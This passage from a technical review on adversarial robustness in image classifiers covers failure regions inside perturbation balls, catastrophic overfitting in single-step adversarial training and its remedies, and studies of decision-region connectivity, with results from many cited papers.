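The control point δ_c starts halfway between δ₁ and δ₂. Thirty optimisation steps then move it to raise the average loss along the curve, and projection keeps the whole curve inside the ball. Kim and colleagues tested 25 images for each norm, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer on ImageNet, and checked 50 points on each curve. For ℓ∞ and ℓ2, the networks misclassified all 50 points on every curve. For ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes, they misclassified 99.9% of the points on CIFAR-10 and 100% on ImageNet.

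In a harder version, every change on the curve had to make the network misclassify two different images. On ImageNet, only about 12–37% of the points on straight lines met this requirement, compared with more than 98% on the optimised curves.

These paths are the most direct evidence that separate maxima in one ball can belong to the same failure region. However, fifty points can miss a narrow gap, and each test joined only two failures, both of which PGD had found easily. The networks also had ordinary training, so the result may not hold for adversarially trained ones, whose failures occupy less of the ball.

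### Failures that most searches miss

Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that their restarts do not rule out isolated maxima with a much higher loss. A longer search found more errors even in their own adversarially trained MNIST network, whose accuracy at a radius of 0.3 fell from 93.2% against a single 40-step PGD run to 89.3% against 20 runs of 100 steps.

Mosbach and colleagues restarted PGD up to 10,000 times on each of 1,000 MNIST images at the same radius. They tested adversarial training and two other defences. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between a network's output scores for pairs of images, and logit squeezing penalises large scores.

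| Training | Accuracy, one run of 40 small steps | One run of 200 large steps | 10,000 runs of 200 large steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |

For clean logit pairing, the final losses on some images varied widely from run to run, and only a few starting points led to a failure. The concentrated losses that Mądry and colleagues found are therefore not a general property of neural networks. Adversarial training did far better, but for 4.7% of the images, repeated runs found failures that a single 200-step run had missed.

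These hard-to-find failures are the best candidates for islands in the ball, but they aren't necessarily islands. PGD follows the slope of the loss, so it has difficulty finding even a large failure region if the slopes around it lead elsewhere, and it easily finds a small island if the slopes across the whole ball lead there.

### Loss fragmentation

PGD can stop early partly because the loss surface of a ReLU network has many kinks. A ReLU neuron passes on its input if that is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The network's scores are linear functions of the image until a neuron switches between these two states, which begins a new linear piece.

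In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) call the division into such pieces "loss fragmentation" and measure it by the share of *unstable* neurons, which are on for some inputs in the ball and off for others. To estimate this share, they add noise to an image 50 times and count the neurons that switch. They draw each noise value from a standard normal distribution, clip it to between −1 and 1, and multiply it by ε, so about a third of the values are ±ε, the limits of the ℓ∞ ball. The estimate is a lower bound because other points in the ball may switch more neurons.

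They compared ordinary and adversarial training with *certified training*, which minimises either a provable upper limit on the worst loss in the ball or a related approximation. The simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), calculates the range of values each layer can take as the input varies over the ball. On MNIST, ordinary training produced the most unstable neurons, adversarial training far fewer, and certified training fewer still. At a radius of 0.1, IBP had about a third as many as EDAC, an advanced form of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the estimated share of unstable neurons ranged from 0.97% to 1.53% across six certified methods, and the provable upper limits ranged from 1.26% to 3.42%.

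This measure can be high even when there are no failures. Mao and colleagues illustrate IBP with a small network whose output is y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum x₁ + x₂ can be positive or negative, so the only neuron is unstable and the function has two linear pieces. But y is never below zero, so if the network is correct whenever y ≥ 0, the box contains no failures. Conversely, a linear classifier has no unstable neurons, yet a single failure region may fill nearly half of the ball around an image it classifies correctly.

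Loss fragmentation sets an upper limit on the number of failure regions in a ball. Within one linear piece, the inputs for which a given wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one form a convex set, which is connected. With ten labels, a piece can therefore contain at most nine separate failure regions. If no neuron is unstable, the whole ball is a single piece, so the limit is nine. But each unstable neuron can double the number of pieces, so 1,000 of them allow up to 2^1000 pieces. For networks of a realistic size, even a small percentage of unstable neurons makes the limit far too high to show whether the failures in the ball form one region or many.

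## How single-step adversarial training can leave failures inside the ball

Adversarial training lowers the loss only at the points its attack finds, so failures that the attack misses can remain inside the ball. With a single-step attack, this can happen on nearly every image. These failures can lie directly between two inputs that the network classifies correctly.

### The fast gradient sign method

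The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, computes one gradient and moves every colour value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

If the loss were linear across the ball, no other perturbation in the ball would raise the loss more than the single-step one. PGD takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each, so it can follow a loss that curves.

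Researchers train with FGSM because it is fast. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) trained CIFAR-10 networks for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) at a radius ε of 8/255. Training took 11.1 hours with seven-step PGD and 3.2 hours with a common variant of FGSM, which starts from a random point in the ball and takes one step of 1.25ε.

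### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training often works well for many epochs and then fails suddenly. Accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero, while accuracy under the training attack stays high or rises. Wong, Rice and Kolter reported this in 2020 and called it *catastrophic overfitting*. The network overfits to the attack rather than to the training images, so the same gap in accuracy appears on test images.

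In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) found that accuracy on held-out images attacked with ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. In a second run with more frequent measurements, the drop took only 75 batches. Accuracy on unaltered images rose during the collapse, so nothing in an ordinary training log would look wrong.

The single-step networks that Kim and colleagues trained had an accuracy of 84.5% on unaltered images, 95.1% under FGSM and 0.1% under 50-step PGD. When they attacked only the images that the networks had classified correctly, 84.4% of all images were still correct. FGSM therefore raised accuracy by correcting about a tenth of all images while causing almost no new errors.

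This is possible because FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change, so the change can carry information about that label. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) similarly explains the collapse as overfitting to a trigger, as in a backdoor attack. In such an attack, a network learns to give a certain label whenever a planted pattern appears.

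### Failures on the way to the training perturbation

Kim and colleagues looked for failures on the straight line from each image to its full-length FGSM perturbation. They took the images that the network classified correctly at both ends of the line and tested 100 points in between. The share of these images with at least one failure rose in epoch 22, just as accuracy under PGD fell. The failures disappeared when the network temporarily recovered, and returned when it collapsed permanently around epoch 72. Networks trained with two-step PGD had no such failures at any point during training.

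Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, compared steps of 20%, 60% and 100% of the FGSM length. Before catastrophic overfitting, longer steps reduced accuracy more. Afterwards, accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the length, or 1.6/255, and rose as the step grew.

*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) gives accuracies at several step lengths for a collapsed CIFAR-10 network and for a network trained with ten-step PGD.

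| Radius of the attack | Collapsed network, FGSM | Collapsed network, PGD | PGD-trained network, FGSM | PGD-trained network, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.2% | 0.2% | 70.9% | 70.5% |
| 5/255 | 91.3% | 0.0% | 64.1% | 63.1% |
| 9/255 | 58.1% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 45.9% |
| 13/255 | 49.3% | 0.1% | 40.7% | 30.3% |
| 17/255 | 41.2% | 0.0% | 31.5% | 17.0% |

The collapsed network's accuracy under FGSM rises by 53 points between 3/255 and 5/255, so the network must misclassify at least 53% of the images at 3/255 and classify them correctly at 5/255. It classifies at least a third of the images correctly at 5/255 but misclassifies them at 9/255. PGD, which can move in any direction, finds a failure within 3/255 of nearly every image.

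### Why training the endpoint can leave the middle wrong

Suppose the loss at a fraction t of the way from an image to its FGSM perturbation is

$$L(t) = 0.1 + 12\,t(1-t)$$

The loss is 0.1 at both ends of the step and 3.1 in the middle. With ten labels, a loss above 2.3 guarantees a mistake, so the network is wrong at least between 24% and 76% of the way along it. The slope at the image is 12, so FGSM takes the full step, as if the loss would keep rising at that rate, to 12.1. It lands where the loss is only 0.1, and training on that point does nothing about the failures in the middle.

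A network can reach this state because it can reduce a high loss at the endpoint either by lowering the loss along the whole segment or by lowering it only near the endpoint. Training on the endpoint alone doesn't favor either solution. Once the loss is lowered only near the endpoint, the attack is harmless and, as Pan notes, the network is effectively training on clean images. This helps explain why it rarely recovers.

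Teymourian and colleagues found further support by training networks at different radii. After a collapse, FGSM accuracy peaked at a longer step length for networks trained at larger radii. The peak need not be exactly at the training length, though. They normally trained their networks at 8/255, yet the accuracy in the table is much higher at 5/255 than at 9/255.

In Pan's experiments, an average of the network's recent weights stayed robust after the current weights had collapsed. Pan moved along a straight line in weight space from the average to the collapsed weights, recomputing the training attack at each point. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD fell by 69–77% of its starting value. Minimising the training loss therefore does little to move the weights back towards the robust ones.

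However, the failures on the FGSM segment may not be the first to appear. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli followed one collapse batch by batch. Between batches 140 and 392, accuracy under PGD fell to zero while accuracy rose at all three FGSM step lengths. The short steps began to cause mistakes only afterwards. The first new failures were therefore mostly in other directions, which the training attack no longer explored. In Kim and colleagues' run, failures on the segment increased as PGD accuracy fell, so the order may depend on the training method.

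### An island or part of a larger region?

A stretch of failures on a line with correct answers at both ends is isolated along that line, but it could be a slice through a large failure region that surrounds the segment.

Kim and colleagues drew planes containing the FGSM direction and a random direction, and saw the area of failures grow as training continued. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli replaced the random direction with the direction of a nearby failure. They found this failure with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the boundary as flat and steps towards it. After the collapse, the nearest failure was much closer to the image, and a new boundary had formed around the FGSM perturbation. Failures might therefore surround the correctly classified inputs near the perturbation.

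Each picture shows a plane for a single image, and a patch of failures that looks closed in that plane may connect to others outside it. Neither paper searched for paths through the failures, so the cross-sections establish that failures lie between correct answers but not that they form isolated regions.

In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's run, PGD could already find failures in nearly every ball before any appeared on the FGSM segment. It is therefore plausible that the failing stretch is where an existing failure region grew across the segment. A new, separate region could have formed there instead, and their measurements do not distinguish the two.

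Training can also collapse without producing this pattern. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also trained a network with a single step of DeepFool, which chooses a different length for each image. Its accuracy under PGD also fell to zero over about 30 epochs, but longer steps remained more harmful than shorter ones, and no new boundary appeared along the attack direction. Accuracy fell because the training perturbations had become too short to cause mistakes.

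### Searching more points or straightening the loss

The most direct remedy is to search more of the ball. Two-step PGD prevented the collapse in Kim and colleagues' experiments, but training took 4.5 hours. They also proposed a method that needs less computation. It keeps the FGSM direction but tests a few evenly spaced points along it, and trains on the nearest one the network misclassifies. With three points, the first is a third of the way along, which would catch the failure in the example above.

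This took 3.9 hours and gave an accuracy of 32.3% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks. Training with two-step PGD reached 34.8%, and training with seven-step PGD reached 39.4%. Removing the failures along one segment per image prevents the collapse, but leaves more failures elsewhere in the ball than training with a multi-step search does.

Another approach is to keep the loss nearly linear, so that the endpoint really is close to the worst point. GradAlign, a method from 2020, trains the network to have similar gradients at an image and at a random point near it. Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, penalise the difference between the loss at the perturbed image and the loss that the gradient predicts:

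$$\left|L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)\right|$$

In the example this difference is 12. Li and Yu found that it jumps when FGSM training collapses. With the penalty, their network reached 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 43.4% for seven-step PGD and 0.0% for plain FGSM. Each epoch with the penalty took 1.5 minutes, compared with 5.4 for PGD.

### Changing the length of the step

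Shorter steps also prevent the collapse, but they weaken the attack. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained with FGSM steps of 5/255 and found a final accuracy of 36.4% under PGD with a radius of 8/255. When they trained with steps of 6/255 and kept the same test radius, the final accuracy was 0.1%.

Kim and colleagues trained a network with the same average step length as their own method, but used one length for all images within each epoch. The network still collapsed, so a shorter average step is not what matters most for preventing this.

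Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, found that images with large gradients are the most likely to trigger a collapse. The loss developed a peak in the middle of the allowed range first for the tenth of images with the largest gradients. They therefore gave these images shorter steps and the rest longer ones. This prevented the collapse even though the average step, at 10.8/255, was longer than the usual 8/255. The method was less reliable at larger radii. When Teymourian and colleagues tested it at 12/255, its accuracy under PGD averaged 12%, versus 37% for their own method, SORA.

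SORA estimates where the loss peaks. Let g be the gradient at the image, p the signs of its components, and g′ the gradient after a step of length α. If the loss is quadratic along the step, its peak is at

$$\alpha^{*} = \frac{\alpha}{1 - p\cdot g'/\|g\|_1}$$

In the example, the slope falls from 12 at the image to −12 at the endpoint. The fraction p·g′/‖g‖₁ is then −1, and the formula gives half the original step, which is where the loss is highest. If the slope hasn't fallen, there is no peak ahead, so SORA uses the longest step it allows.

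Training already computes both gradients, so the estimate adds almost no computation. In practice, SORA replaces the α in the numerator with a small constant, applies a running average of the fraction to later batches, and draws a separate step size between zero and α* for each colour value. On CIFAR-10, it almost always allowed the longest step. On PathMNIST, a set of small tissue images, it kept adjusting the step length and reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 0.4% for FGSM.

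### Removing harmless training examples

Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, focuses on *abnormal adversarial examples*, training examples whose perturbations lower the loss instead of raising it. They become much more common at the collapse, and training on them distorts the boundary further and produces more of them. Lin prevented the collapse with a penalty that suppresses them. On PathMNIST, however, Teymourian and colleagues tested this method with its published settings and measured only 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. Tuning raised its accuracy under ten-step PGD to 32.6%, still below the 45.6% SORA reached under the same attack.

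Pan's remedy acts on the weights. After each epoch, training measures accuracy under PGD on held-out images, and if this has dropped more than 8 points below its best value, the average of recent weights replaces the current ones. Pan compared the method with results from *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which tests more than twenty fast methods with the same network designs and training settings. These are some of the accuracies under AutoAttack, including two datasets with more classes than CIFAR-10:

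| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% |
| Several points along the step (Kim and colleagues) | 38.3% | 18.8% | 11.9% |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% |
| Suppressing abnormal examples, with added noise | 47.4% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Resetting the weights (Pan) | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% |
| Multi-step PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% |
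| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% |

The figure for FGSM is well above zero because the benchmark keeps the weights from each run's best epoch, which can come before the collapse. In this comparison, the best single-step method now matches or slightly exceeds multi-step PGD and takes about half as long to train.

Resetting the weights doesn't account for all of that gain. Pan's method also penalises differences between the network's scores for an image and for its perturbed version, and on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet the reset never occurred. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without the reset and none of four with it. Pan calculates that four successful runs are still compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The reset also doesn't work for plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights gradually collapse too.

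### How a weak search hides the failures

Testing only with FGSM would have put the robust accuracy of Kim and colleagues' networks at 95.1%. Adding a few more attack steps doesn't always correct this overestimate. During one collapse, Pan measured a rise in accuracy to 86% under three-step PGD, while the network failed against ten-step PGD.

A weak search can miss failures in two ways. One long step can jump over them and land on a correctly classified input, as in the example. Several short steps can stall because the network has become so confident that the loss is almost flat around the image, even though a longer search would reach a failure. Researchers call this *gradient masking* because the gradient no longer leads a short search to existing failures.

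Some warning signs appear even when the attack causes few mistakes. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) measures the length of the changes that a multi-step attack produces. The length dropped sharply as the network collapsed, and a two-step attack revealed the drop even though it fooled the network on only 16% of images. Teymourian and colleagues compare the gradient directions before and after the training step. In one run, the directions began to diverge about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

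Ten-step PGD can miss a collapse too. One of Pan's networks kept a high accuracy under this attack on held-out images after losing its robustness on the test set. Strong attacks can also give different results for methods that sometimes collapse. For ELLE, a single-step method that encourages local linearity, average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 32.5% under AutoAttack and 39.8% under another strong attack. For every other method in Pan's comparison, accuracy on that dataset differed by at most 0.2 points between the two attacks.

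## Are decision regions connected across the whole input space?

A failure inside a perturbation ball may belong to a region that extends far beyond the ball. To see how far, researchers have looked for paths across the whole input space. They study decision regions instead of failure sets because most of the space has no correct label. In image classifiers, they have connected every pair of same-label images they tried. But their tests could easily miss disconnected pieces, and few of the networks were adversarially trained.

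### What the width of a network allows

Some networks cannot learn a decision region made of separate pieces. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, proved that every decision region is connected if the network meets three conditions. No hidden layer may be wider than the layer before it, starting from the input. The weight matrices must have full rank, which is almost always true in practice. The activation function must be continuous, strictly increasing and able to output any real number. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero, meets this last condition.

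The proof works backwards from the output. The network classifies an input as "cat" when the "cat" score is higher than every other score, and the scores are linear functions of the last hidden layer. The "cat" region in that layer's space is therefore an intersection of half-spaces, which is connected. Undoing the activation function only stretches the region, so it stays connected. Undoing the weight matrix also keeps it connected, provided the layer is no wider than the one before. A wider layer's values fill only a thin sheet within its space, and a connected region can meet that sheet in several separate places, just as a letter C can meet a vertical line in two.

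Nguyen and colleagues trained a network with two inputs and three hidden neurons, one more than the theorem allows, and its decision region was disconnected. The theorem also fails for ordinary ReLU, for which they constructed a region in two pieces with only two neurons per layer.

A weaker result does cover ReLU. Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, proved that if no layer is wider than the input, every connected component of a decision region is unbounded. A small patch of "dog" answers surrounded by "cat" answers would be a bounded component, so these networks cannot have one. The guarantee covers the whole input space, including inputs with impossible colour values, so two pieces that are separate among valid images may be connected only outside the valid range.

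Most image classifiers are too wide for either theorem to apply. For example, a CIFAR-100 image has 3,072 colour values, but the first layer of the CIFAR-100 network that Swaminathan and Akgün tested produces 65,536, so the network's architecture doesn't rule out islands.

Connected decision regions are not always an advantage. Nguyen and colleagues made two classes by rotating a handwritten 1. The first class contained rotations of up to 5 degrees, and the second contained rotations of 15 to 20 degrees to the left or right. The second class therefore has two separate parts, but the network was narrow enough for the theorem to apply, so its decision region had to join them. They found a path from a left-turned digit to a right-turned one that passed through an altered digit from the first class. At 10,000 steps along each half of the path, the network confidently chose the second class, even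 for images that looked like the first. They concluded that a network must be wide enough to form separate decision regions when a class has separate parts.

### Paths between images with the same label

For wider networks, the evidence comes from searches for paths between images. Fawzi and colleagues tested CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. To connect two images with the same label, they first tried the straight line between them. If the line left the decision region, they took its midpoint and, if the midpoint had a different label, moved it by the smallest change that restored the label. They then tried to connect the midpoint to each image in the same way, dividing the path further until every sampled point had the right label.

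Each path connected an ordinary photograph to a second photograph with the same label, a photograph of something else altered to get that label, or random static altered to get it. The method found a path for all 1,000 pairs of each kind. If the pairs are a random sample, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such pairs are disconnected. Every midpoint that the method moved also had to connect to both ends, so none of them was in a separate region with the same label.

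The paths were nearly straight, but the regions are not convex. A random mixture of two photographs with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, but a mixture of five or more usually did not. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, 89% of the straight lines between correctly classified ship images stayed inside the "ship" region.

Fawzi and colleagues also found a likely reason why straight lines work so well. They identified 200 directions in which the decision boundary of a small CIFAR-10 network bends most strongly, and to which the network is most sensitive. The component of a typical adversarial change in these directions was 64% of its length, compared with 25% for a random change and 10% for the difference between two photographs. A straight line from one photograph to another therefore mostly avoids the directions to which the network is most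 sensitive.

Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, set a stricter requirement: the loss for the shared label must stay below 0.001 along the whole path, so the network gives that label a probability of at least 99.9% throughout. They found the point with the highest loss on the straight line between two inputs, moved it sideways to lower its loss, and drew new lines from it to both ends. For two ImageNet photographs of the same class, one bend was usually enough, and it changed the picture too little to notice.

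The path between a photograph of a golf ball and a picture of a revolver altered to look like a golf ball to the network needed more bends. Across 5,000 pairs of each kind, the highest loss on the straight line averaged 2.27 between two photographs and 5.82 between a photograph and an adversarial example. A loss of 5.82 means the network gives the shared label a probability of 0.3%, so straight lines to adversarial examples usually leave the decision region. Vrabel and colleagues found a bent path in every example where they searched for one.

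Vrabel and colleagues also connected two inputs in an untrained network. They conjecture that paths exist mainly because the space has so many dimensions. Suppose we divide the space of CIFAR-10 images into small cubes and give each cube one of ten labels at random. Each cube shares a face with 6,144 others, about 614 of which have the same label. With so many ways to continue, two random cubes with the same label are almost certain to be connected. This is an example of *percolation*, originally studied as the flow of liquid through porous material. Real networks don't label neighbouring cubes independently, but they expect the similarity between neighbours to make connections even easier. They only sketch a proof, and it covers only untrained networks.

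### Filling loops

A connected region can still have a hole through it. Two paths between the same images may then pass on opposite sides of the hole, so that neither can slide onto the other without leaving the region. Together they form a loop that no surface inside the region can fill. A connected region is *simply connected* if every loop in it can be filled by a surface inside the region.

Swaminathan and Akgün tried to fill loops in image classifiers. They joined four images with the same label into a ring, using the path method of Fawzi and colleagues, and stretched a surface across it by blending the four images. The procedure then works as follows:

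1. Check the network's label at a grid of points on each patch of the surface.
2. If any label is wrong, split the patch into four.
3. If a new corner has the wrong label, move it slightly until the label is right.
4. Repeat until every patch passes the grid check or is tiny and has the right label at all four corners.

"Tiny" means that the root-mean-square difference between any two corners is at most half a grey level per colour value. If any patch still fails after 14 rounds of splitting, the loop counts as unresolved.

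The procedure filled all 6,000 loops in six ImageNet networks, including convolutional networks and transformers, and never took more than 10 rounds. On CIFAR-100, it filled all 2,000 loops in two trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in two networks with random weights. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because a random network gives almost every image the same label, and Swaminathan and Akgün had to subtract each label's average score to get enough different regions. The 643 unresolved loops may also have fillings that the procedure did not find within its limits.

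To test whether the procedure detects holes, they ran it on an artificial region with a known hole. The loop around the hole remained unresolved when the hole's radius was at least half a grey level, but at a quarter of a grey level or less, the procedure missed the hole and accepted the surface. They also rechecked two of the ImageNet surfaces at 8,450 points and found the wrong label at six of them, all inside tiny patches.

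Half a grey level is a coarse resolution compared with the distance to a failure. Across the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, it adds up to an ℓ2 distance of about 0.11, and Paiton and colleagues found that about half of CIFAR-10 images have a failure roughly that close in an ordinarily trained network. At finer resolutions of a quarter and an eighth of a grey level, the procedure filled 332 of 339 ImageNet loops. It failed on the other seven because it could not move a corner back into the region.

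### Why these tests miss islands

A path test only covers components that contain one of its endpoints. The endpoints in these experiments were photographs, altered photographs and altered static, so a component that contains none of these has no effect on the result.

The percolation example shows how many islands such a test could miss. The chance that a cube has no neighbour with the same label is 0.9^6144, or about 10^−281, so a test of random pairs would never find one. But if the cubes are as wide as the standard perturbation ball, there are about 10^3613 of them, and about 10^3332 would be isolated. Real networks are far less random, so this figure is not an estimate for them, but it shows that there can be an enormous number of islands even when nearly all pairs are connected.

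Loop tests miss islands for a different reason. Removing a disc from a region of the plane leaves a hole, and no surface within the region can fill a loop around it. In three dimensions, a surface stretched across a loop around a missing ball can bulge to one side and avoid the hole. A hole blocks a loop only if it is a tunnel that runs all the way through the region. In higher dimensions, too, removing a ball leaves every loop fillable. Every loop in the "cat" region could therefore be fillable even if the region contained a million round islands of "dog" answers.

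The hole in Swaminathan and Akgün's control was a tunnel, round in two of the 3,072 dimensions and unbounded in the other 3,070. The control therefore confirms that the procedure can detect tunnels above a certain size, but it could miss an island of any size.

The procedure may even have met islands and gone around them. For a typical loop in the trained CIFAR-100 networks, it moved more than 5,000 corners that had the wrong label. The experiment did not determine whether those corners were on islands or in large neighbouring regions.

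A topological test for a round island would need to surround it with a closed surface and check whether that surface can be filled. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, the surface has 3,071 dimensions, so even a grid on it with two points per dimension would have about 10^924 points.

Fawzi and colleagues, Vrabel and colleagues, and Swaminathan and Akgün did not test any adversarially trained networks. The theorems of Nguyen and colleagues and of Beise and colleagues apply only to narrow networks, but they hold for any weights that meet their conditions, including weights produced by adversarial training.

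### From a goose to a dog

*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) tested adversarially trained networks for *under-sensitivity*, which means that a network keeps the same prediction even when the input has changed enough that the prediction should change too. The method, *level set traversal*, starts from one image, such as a goose, and moves towards another, such as a Scottish terrier, while keeping the network's confidence in the label "goose" high.

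Let Δ be the difference between the terrier and the current image x, and let g be the gradient of the loss for the label "goose". Moving along g changes the loss fastest, while a small move perpendicular to g hardly changes it. Each step therefore removes the part of Δ that lies along g and moves a small fraction η of what remains:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \eta\left(\Delta - \frac{\Delta\cdot g}{\|g\|^{2}}\,g\right) + s$$

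The term s is a small correction that lowers the "goose" loss, because a finite step along a curved surface drifts off it. For ImageNet, Balasubramanian and colleagues used η = 0.01 and 400 steps, and stopped early if confidence fell by more than 0.2.

An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 was still highly confident that an image showed a goose after the image had been altered to look just like a terrier. Across about 1,000 starting images with five targets each, the final images differed from their targets by a root mean square of 0.008, or about 2 of the 255 brightness steps.

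Keeping the label hardly slowed the approach to the target. If each step covered a full 1% of the remaining distance, 100 steps would reduce it to 37%. In a smaller test, the difference from the target fell at almost exactly that rate, from 0.141 after 100 steps to 0.052 after 200 and 0.019 after 300. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, removing one direction from each step leaves nearly all of the step intact.

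The method follows a curved route, but the straight line from the goose to the final picture also stayed in the "goose" region. The network's average confidence along such lines was 0.96, and it fell rapidly just past their ends. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the region as star-like, with the original image at the centre and a long arm reaching almost to each target. Since they could choose almost any image as a target, a single connected region may have as many arms as there are images in all other classes.

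Ordinary adversarial examples don't lie on such arms. Balasubramanian and colleagues altered 1,000 images with a standard targeted attack and drew a straight line from each to a real image of the target class. Typical confidence in the target class was high at both ends but fell to almost zero in between. They call these attacks disconnected, which is true only along the straight line, because Fawzi and colleagues and Vrabel and colleagues found bent paths connecting the same kind of pair. A terrier image altered by an attack and one reached by level set traversal can look the same and both be labeled "goose", but only the second is connected to the goose image by a straight line.

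### Larger confident regions after adversarial training

To measure more than single lines, Balasubramanian and colleagues drew triangles between images. One corner is the original image, and the other two are final pictures for different targets, such as a terrier and a meerkat that the network labels "goose". They measured the network's confidence in the original label at 66 evenly spaced points in each triangle. The adversarially trained networks were trained with an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. DeiT-S is a small vision transformer.

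| Network | Confidence on the original image | Mean confidence in the triangle | Share of the triangle at most 0.3 below the original | Difference from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.99 | 0.56 | 54% | 0.008 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 0.88 | 0.83 | 88% | 0.029 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 0.85 | 0.68 | 73% | 0.011 |
| DeiT-S, adversarial | 0.76 | 0.59 | 76% | 0.046 |

For the ResNet-50, mean confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.83 after adversarial training, even though the network was less confident on the original images. The regions also extend far beyond the training radius. In the adversarially trained network's final pictures, the colour value furthest from the target differed from it by an average of 190 steps out of 255, while the threat model allows only 4. Some of these pictures had faint traces of the original image, but they still looked like the target.

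However, the triangles are not quite comparable. The adversarially trained network's final images are further from their targets, and high confidence is easier to maintain across a triangle whose corners fall short of the targets. When Balasubramanian and colleagues ran the search on the ordinary ResNet-50 for only 100 steps, its mean confidence was 0.91.

We can partly correct for this by comparing the networks at similar distances. The ordinary network's mean confidence was 0.70 after 200 steps, when the difference was 0.052, and 0.61 after 300 steps, when the difference was 0.019. The adversarially trained network's difference was between these two, at 0.029, but its confidence was higher than both, at 0.83. So the shorter distance explains some of the increase for the ResNet-50, but probably not all of it.

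The DeiT-S shows little sign of an increase. After adversarial training, its mean confidence in the triangles fell from 0.68 to 0.59, but barely changed as a fraction of its confidence on the original images, from 80% to 78%. Its final images also stopped further from their targets, which should have made the triangles easier to fill.

On CIFAR-10, confidence fell by no more than 0.1 from the original over more than 99% of the triangle for three adversarially trained networks, compared with 81% for an ordinarily trained one. But their final pictures differed from the targets by 0.109 to 0.127, compared with 0.020 for the ordinary network, so the shorter distance covered could explain much of this gap.

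A confident answer in a triangle may not be a failure, because a point near the middle blends a goose, a terrier and a meerkat and may have no correct label. But at 38 of the 66 points, the original image makes up less than a third of the blend, so "goose" is hard to defend. The adversarially trained ResNet-50's confidence was at most 0.3 lower than on the original image at about 58 points on average. Only 28 points lie outside the group of 38, so at least about 30 of those 58 must be in it. For the ordinary network, the same calculation gives a minimum of only about 8.

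Adversarial training can therefore enlarge the connected regions in which a network is confidently wrong, at least in this ResNet-50. This is compatible with the training objective, which penalises failures only inside the balls around training images. The larger regions also make it more likely that a direct path joins the failures near the terrier and the meerkat, without going back through correctly classified pictures of the goose. Balasubramanian and colleagues did not test for such paths.

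## What robustness inside a perturbation ball leaves unmeasured

Robust accuracy depends only on a model's predictions inside the perturbation balls around the test images, so it doesn't count the altered terrier images that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified as geese. It also leaves out several other kinds of failure. Defenders have a reply to each omission, but some of the replies conflict.

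### Failed attacks and proofs

Robust accuracies usually come from RobustBench (*A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*), a public ranking that tests defended networks with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the 186 adversarially trained networks in the ranking with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 network correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% under attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. In late 2020, the best network reached 65.87% under attack.

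The usual radius for ImageNet is 4/255. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached 71.0% robust accuracy at that radius with a billion-parameter network trained on more than a billion images. No ImageNet network in Bunzel's comparison is as robust.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a newer CIFAR-10 result of 76.63% at 8/255, slightly higher than RobustBench's best. The network's answers are partly random, so AutoAttack has to average its gradients over repeated runs, 20 in this case, which means the two figures come from different tests.

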